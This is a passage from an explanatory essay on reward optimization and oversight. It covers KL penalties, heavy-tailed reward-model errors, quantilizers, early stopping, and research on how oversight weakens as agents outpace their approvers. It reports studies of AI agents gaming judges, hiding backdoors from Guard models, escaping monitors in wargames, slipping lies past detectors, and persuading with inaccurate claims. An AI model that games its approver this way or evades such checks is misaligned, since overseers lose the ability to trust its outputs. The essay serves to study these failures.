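Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a developer should let the policy move, given how much preference data went into the reward model. In their theoretical model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the expected gain in true reward can't exceed

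σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that an answer in the data is also a candidate for the prompt at hand. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data can help pick the best of those, and the best of many normal draws improves only slowly as their number grows. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), moving further from the reference can't bring any more true reward and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, that point is at about 8 nats.

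Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak score grew in line with √(ln M) as they raised M from 600 to 300,000, and for the smallest reward model this formula explained 99.2% of the variation. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes the two, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(ln M) by only about 40%, so extra data gives a developer little extra room to optimize. They reweighted or selected existing answers without training a chatbot, and used no human ratings.

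A KL penalty doesn't guarantee that training stays on the rising part of the curve. Wang and colleagues planted biases in an AI judge and used a training objective they describe as KL-regularized. The planted bias still took over in six of their eight runs.

### Why the shape of the error matters

In the simplest model, value keeps rising however hard the agent optimizes. Suppose V and e are independent and normally distributed across the reference's answers, with standard deviations σᵥ and σₑ. Weighting each answer by exp(A/β) then raises

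average value by σᵥ²/β, and average error by σₑ²/β

Halving β doubles both. Approval rises more than value does, but value still rises without limit as β shrinks. The KL in this model is (σᵥ² + σₑ²)/(2β²), so the gain in value grows with the square root of the KL, much like the early part of the measured curves.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. Weakening the KL penalty can raise value without limit if value has no upper limit, error is independent of value, and both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme cases become rare at least exponentially fast. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

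With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme cases are less rare than that, the whole gain can vanish. Suppose scores have no maximum, and under the reference policy the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³. An agent could behave normally except for one action in 1,000, for which it picks something that the approver overrates by more than 1,000 points. Its average approval rises by about a point or more. The reference takes such actions once in a billion times, so the KL is about

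0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000000001) − 0.001 ≈ 0.013 nats

An agent that did this once in a million actions, with errors above a million points, would gain as much approval using about 0.00003 nats. Its average value would hardly change, because it would almost always act as before. If the chance of an error above t fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the first of these tricks would take about 1 nat instead of 0.013.

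The proof shows that such policies exist under heavy-tailed errors, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let approval and distance both grow, and possibly value too. They worry more about a hard cap on KL. An agent near the cap can raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme, and can stay within the cap by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

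They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 chatbot-written texts were approximately normally distributed. When they searched for text that the larger model overrated, they found nothing useful to an agent either, because producing the best such text 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so a better search might still find an extreme error.

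If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold score fell in the OpenAI experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value aren't independent. In their example, the approver judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors that average zero on middling ones. The highest scores then go to overrated middling answers, and selecting harder for approval finds more of them. Gao and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so its scores are less reliable.

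Capping the score rules out heavy tails, and a score that runs from 0 to 1 already has a cap. The cap prevents the most extreme failure but not the ordinary one, since the flawed answer in the table needed an error of only 0.6. A cap can also distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to limit the size of its biggest losses.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

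A quantilizer limits each action's probability directly. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

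No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline, whatever errors the approver makes. Suppose 0.1% of baseline actions are harmful and q is 0.01. In the worst case, the approver overrates every harmful action, so they all fall within the top 1% and make up a tenth of it, which makes the chance of harm 10%.

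A KL limit gives much weaker protection against the same danger. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats from its baseline. Another policy with the same KL divergence could take harmful actions about 75% of the time, because KL averages over actions, so a policy can make a few actions much more likely and still stay within the limit.

Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, since the approver can't pick a harmful answer unless the chatbot writes one. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, a set of 100 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. A developer can therefore get this protection by sampling, without building a quantilizer. It is less clear how to train a quantilizer, and a reply in the comments on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organization, calls this an open problem.

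The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. For the pair of answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would give the flawed answer 2% of the time and the sound one 98%, for an average value of 0.79, which is higher than any row in the table. But if the trusted distribution gave the flawed answer half the time, the same quantilizer would always give the flawed answer.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much good the score can overlook. Otherwise the baseline's average might look acceptable only because a few very good actions offset many harmful ones, and the quantilizer might drop the very good ones.

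He tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a deliberately poor score. In one of them, a pinball game, an agent could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three tasks and did worse on the true goal than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of human players in a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human attempts, so they only approximated the policy in the proof.

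Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. With a 10% limit on the chance of a harmful action at each step, the chance of at least one in 20 steps could be as high as 88%, compared with 2% for the baseline. A plan that needs three particular actions could become a million (100³) times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it has to assume a form of independence between the costs. Myopic training removes the incentive to build such plans, but risk still accumulates over many separate steps, so dividing a task into more, shorter steps can increase the total risk.

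### Stopping early

A developer can stop training before quality falls. Stopping when approval peaks doesn't work, because approval may keep rising long after quality has started to fall.

A fixed stopping point doesn't work well either. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the task and the planted bias. Stopping at step 100 would have been too late for two of the six hacked runs and would have given up more than 350 steps of training in two others. Even the researchers, who could see the judge's score without the planted bonus, couldn't always tell exactly when hacking began. For the run with the biased output format, reasonable thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

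Early stopping therefore needs a trusted measure of value, but for far fewer answers than training does. Suppose experts rate 200 answers at each of ten points in training and spend three hours on each answer. This takes 6,000 hours, a fiftieth of the time needed to rate a training set of 100,000 answers with the same care. If the value of individual answers has a standard deviation of 0.2, samples of 200 would usually reveal a drop of 0.05 in the average.

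For the painkiller question, those experts would have to be pharmacists, since the original raters might keep approving the wrong drug and see no reason to stop. An average over all questions could also hide a decline on the few about drug interactions. Whichever point the developer picks, the chatbot will already have learned some gaming. Even in the table row with the best value, the share of flawed answers is nearly five times what it was before training.

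### Distance is not danger

A KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference, whether or not it is harmful. Suppose a chatbot names each of the two painkillers half the time. Training it to name the wrong one 90% of the time adds only 0.37 nats of KL. Training it to always answer in rhyme, if it previously did so once in a million times, would add almost 14 nats and harm nobody. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes increase the KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

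This is an argument for limiting an agent by what its approver can follow, as MONA does. Farquhar and colleagues want to keep the agent to strategies that the approver understands, even if those strategies are far from what the reference policy would do. But that limit doesn't stop an agent from learning a single answer that the approver misunderstands. A KL penalty or a quantilizer can keep such an answer rare if the reference policy rarely gives it, even when nobody has noticed that it is wrong. The two limits guard against different failures, and a developer can use both.

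Both also reduce performance. A MONA agent won't learn a brilliant move that its approver mistakes for a blunder. An agent with a KL penalty may seldom make a brilliant move even when the approver recognizes it. Suppose the reference gives a brilliant answer once in 1,000 times, and the approver correctly scores it 1. At β = 0.1, the brilliant answer ends up 0.015 times as likely as the sound one. Lowering β to 0.03 makes it 1.6 times as likely, but also raises the flawed answer from 0.05 to 0.56 times as likely as the sound one. The penalty depends only on how rare an answer was under the reference, so a developer can't relax it for the brilliant answer without also relaxing it for the flawed one.

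## How the risk changes as agents become more capable than their approvers

Developers keep training more capable models, while the people who rate them stay about as capable. A penalty on distance from a reference policy doesn't solve this, because the reference usually comes from the new model too. An agent can surpass its approver by getting better at finding the approver's errors, getting better at producing persuasive content, or learning more facts that the approver can't check.

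An agent gets better at finding the approver's errors when it more often writes answers that the approver misjudges, whether or not it is looking for those errors. Persuasive skill makes an error larger. For example, a better argument for the wrong painkiller raises the approver's rating from seven to nine. An agent that knows more than the approver can also be wrong, or hide something, in ways the approver can't notice. Only this last problem applies to the plagiarized analysis, which the agent copied from a book the approver hadn't read.

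An approver who knows enough to judge an answer can still have other weaknesses. A pharmacist has the knowledge to judge the painkiller answer, but might trust any answer that cites a familiar textbook, and training could teach the agent to exploit that habit.

### When judging is easier than producing

Approval can train an agent to surpass its approver because people can often recognize better work than they can produce. Lindner told Filan that he finds research proposals much easier to evaluate than to come up with. He often reads a student's proposal and thinks someone should carry it out, though it wouldn't have occurred to him. He expects feedback like this could train an agent to be much better at research than he is.

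AlphaGo's surprising move may also have been easier to judge than to find. Filan pointed out that its opponent, Lee Sedol, studied the move at length instead of dismissing it. Filan thought a top player might have scored it highly, but a 5-dan amateur, who is strong but well below professional level, would not. He suggested training a Go program with such an amateur as its approver to see how far the program could surpass the amateur.

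Judging stays easier when the answer itself shows how good it is, as a solved sudoku does. It gets harder when the approver has to redo the work or needs a fact from elsewhere. Even when a check is easy, the approver has to actually do it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. An AI judge with seven billion parameters accepted the answer.

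Farquhar and colleagues warn that an incomprehensible strategy may be good in a way nobody has discovered, or bad but highly rewarded because the reward doesn't fit such an unfamiliar situation. They don't think people can always tell which. In Go, the result of the game helps to show whether the strategy was good, but a research proposal may take two years to fail. Training would favour the proposals that impress Lindner, and his experience shows only that it is easy to form opinions about proposals, not that those opinions are accurate.

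### Oversight as a contest between ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Each model has an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, for each role. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

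1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, one 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

The researchers related these ratings to general ability, using the models' scores on Chatbot Arena. They assumed a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model can play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern. The researchers then applied the approach to four oversight games.

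| Game | Houdini's task | Which role improved with general ability | Predicted oversight success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | Both, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue an assigned side before a judge, who is the Guard | Mainly the Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Both, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
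| Wargames | Escape from a monitor in a role-played scenario | Mainly the Guard | 9.4% |

The result for debate is no better than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The percentages are for a chain of overseers in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check must succeed. Engels and colleagues chose the number of links that gave the best result. Christiano had hoped for a similar arrangement when he suggested that people could use each agent to help evaluate its successor.

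A chain helps only in some games. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, one check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two checks across 200-point gaps both succeed only 6% of the time (0.24²). If the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one check succeeds 50% of the time and two both succeed 58% of the time (0.76²). On these assumptions, the chain helps when overseeing is the easier role. Similarly, approval can train an agent beyond its approver when judging is easier than producing.

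The predictions are extrapolations. The tested models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of at most 274 points. To predict results for a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended their straight lines and assumed that neither role levels off. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis didn't clearly win more than half their games against the weakest Guards, which is far from the predicted 10% success rate for oversight. Stronger Houdinis did better in that game mainly because they wrote more working backdoors, and those backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard than working backdoors written by weaker models.

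Chatbot Arena ratings are an awkward measure of ability here because they come from people's votes for the replies they prefer, so a model that is good at winning approval will look more capable. The researchers also prompted their Houdinis to deceive and did not train them against the Guards, so the models could not learn a particular Guard's weaknesses.

### The gap or the approver?

Wang tested whether the capability gap between agent and approver matters more than how good the approver is. He trained two small agents on school mathematics with several AI judges, in 12 agent-judge pairs. The better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, the less deeply the agent fooled it (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the judge's capability lead over the agent was only −0.30, and the data are also compatible with no relationship. In one prespecified comparison,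 the agent whose judge had the larger lead fooled that judge about 3.5 times sooner.

This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models can withstand more optimization. But 12 pairs were too few to separate the two explanations formally, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the agent. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that are more capable than their approvers, as the agent was in the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Even Wang's best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

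### Persuading people better than experts can

There is direct evidence that AI systems are now more persuasive than people, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had.

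The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the positions, prepared for about eight hours on average, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
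|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

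Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

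This is only indirect evidence about approval in training. Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds about policy, which they can do for good reasons. Unlike paid raters, the participants had no duty to check anything, and the researchers prompted the models to persuade but didn't train them on anyone's scores. The experiments also compared AI with people, so they don't show how fast persuasive skill grows from one model to the next.

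The participants' ratings of their partners more closely resemble approval. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's responses lowered its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each. People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Training an agent on such ratings would probably lead it to make many claims, whether or not they were true.

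When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion, but such fading wouldn't protect training, because the developer records the score at once.

### Lie detectors for larger models

Oversight might keep up with a more capable agent if it can use the agent's internal activity. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The lie detector was a probe trained on examples of truthful and deceptive responses.

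The detector was used only to prepare the preference data, sending suspicious responses to an expensive, careful labeller and the rest to a cheap one. Training then followed the usual RLHF procedure.

Both labellers were simulated. In a comparison with a truthful response, a lie that the detector had missed won about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie won about 12%. With a detector that catches 60% of lies, the average lie therefore wins

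0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.12 ≈ 36%

of comparisons, so lying at random doesn't pay. But an agent that learns which lies escape the detector can win 73% of the time, which is why the detector's misses matter so much.

When the detector caught 99% of lies in the data, undetected deceptive responses fell from 34% of the trained agent's responses for the smallest Llama model (one billion parameters) to 14% for the largest. The trend was clear across Llama models when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and weaker below that. In a second family, Qwen, there was no significant trend when the detector caught 70% of lies or fewer.

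With the less sensitive detectors, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies, which should have made the agents more deceptive. However, the larger agents already lied less before reinforcement learning began, and a KL limit kept them close to that starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this offset the larger reward models' stronger preference for lies.

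A high catch rate can also come with too many false alarms. In one setup, the researchers trained the detector on responses from other sources but trained the agent on its own responses. For a model with eight billion parameters, the most sensitive detectors flagged more than half of the truthful responses. Sending all of these to the careful labeller would remove most of the savings. A cheaper version gave every flagged response a low score without a second look, and it led to about as little undetected deception as using the careful labeller.

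The simulated cheap labeller was equally easy to fool at every model size, so the experiment tests whether a detector still works as agents get larger, but not what happens when they become more persuasive or know more than the labeller. The deception was also visible from the conversation's context, for instance when a model concealed something its instructions contained. A lie detector might not flag a chatbot that sincerely believes in the wrong painkiller.

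### Fewer tricks or better ones

Whether training teaches a more capable agent to game its approver depends on whether the approver gives a higher score to the agent's best sound answer or its best flawed one. In the earlier example, the sound answer scored 0.8 and lost to a flawed one that scored 0.9. If a better agent can write a sound answer that scores 0.95, training will favour that answer over the old flawed one. But the agent's flawed answers may also score higher, say 0.97, or the approver may not see what makes the new sound answer better and still give it 0.8. In either case, training will still favour a flawed answer.

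If more capable agents need fewer tricks, the approval they receive should match the quality of their work more closely. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar trend among coding agents. Nearly all the models did well on the tests they could see, so those scores barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. The more capable models did better on held-out tests, but even the strongest had a gap between their visible and held-out scores. This result bears less on human approvers because, unlike a test suite, they can be persuaded.

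Better agents may also make better critics. If so, approvers who use the newest model as a helper should accept no more of its wrong answers than they did with its predecessor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working without it. This supports using an agent to help its approver, but the assistant in the study had not been trained to win the participants' approval on the task.

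On the pessimistic view, the remaining errors will be ones that approvers rarely catch. This can be true even while the number of accepted mistakes falls. Suppose an old agent is wrong 40% of the time and approvers accept 40% of its wrong answers, while its successor is wrong 10% of the time and approvers accept 90% of its wrong answers. Accepted mistakes fall from 16% to 9% of all answers, but the share of errors that approvers catch falls from 60% to 10%.

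| | Old agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 16% of all answers | 9% of all answers |
| Wrong answers that raters reject | 24% of all answers | 1% of all answers |

The successor is more useful and misleads people less often. But a developer who counts only the mistakes that raters catch would see a 96% drop, while the mistakes that raters accept have fallen by less than half. Raters also approve nearly all of the successor's wrong answers, which matters most for questions where a single mistake could do serious harm.

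Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by keeping the approvers fixed, training several generations of agents on tasks with known answers, and recording how often the agents are wrong and how often approvers accept those wrong answers. They would need to repeat this with the newest agent as a critic. The studies above each cover part of this. Wang trained agents against fixed judges, but the agents were small and mostly had not overtaken their judges. Engels and colleagues compared many models but did not train any.

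### A step size that stops being safe

Farquhar and colleagues limit a step by what the approver can evaluate and how much harm the agent could do, and both limits depend on the agent. If one agent writes a single function in an hour and its successor writes and installs a whole application in the same time, an hour-long step by the successor gives the approver much more to check and the agent much more opportunity to do damage.

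A successor can also exploit an error that its predecessor never found, even if the step involves no more work. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern that fooled the judge took hold after the judge had rewarded it 234 to 804 times. Suppose a judge accepts a certain kind of bad answer 90% of the time, and training collects 256 answers per update. An agent that writes such an answer once in 100,000 attempts would need about 217,000 updates to be rewarded for it 500 times, while a successor that writes it once in 100 attempts would need about 217. Reinforcement would speed up both, but the first agent could still finish training without exposing the problem.

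Developers therefore have to test the approver again on each new agent's work, and probably during training too, since an agent can overtake its approver partway through a run. A shorter step may be enough if, for instance, the approver had trouble following a long piece of work. If the new agent is ahead because it knows more, shortening the step may not help, just as it didn't in the example of the wrong painkiller.
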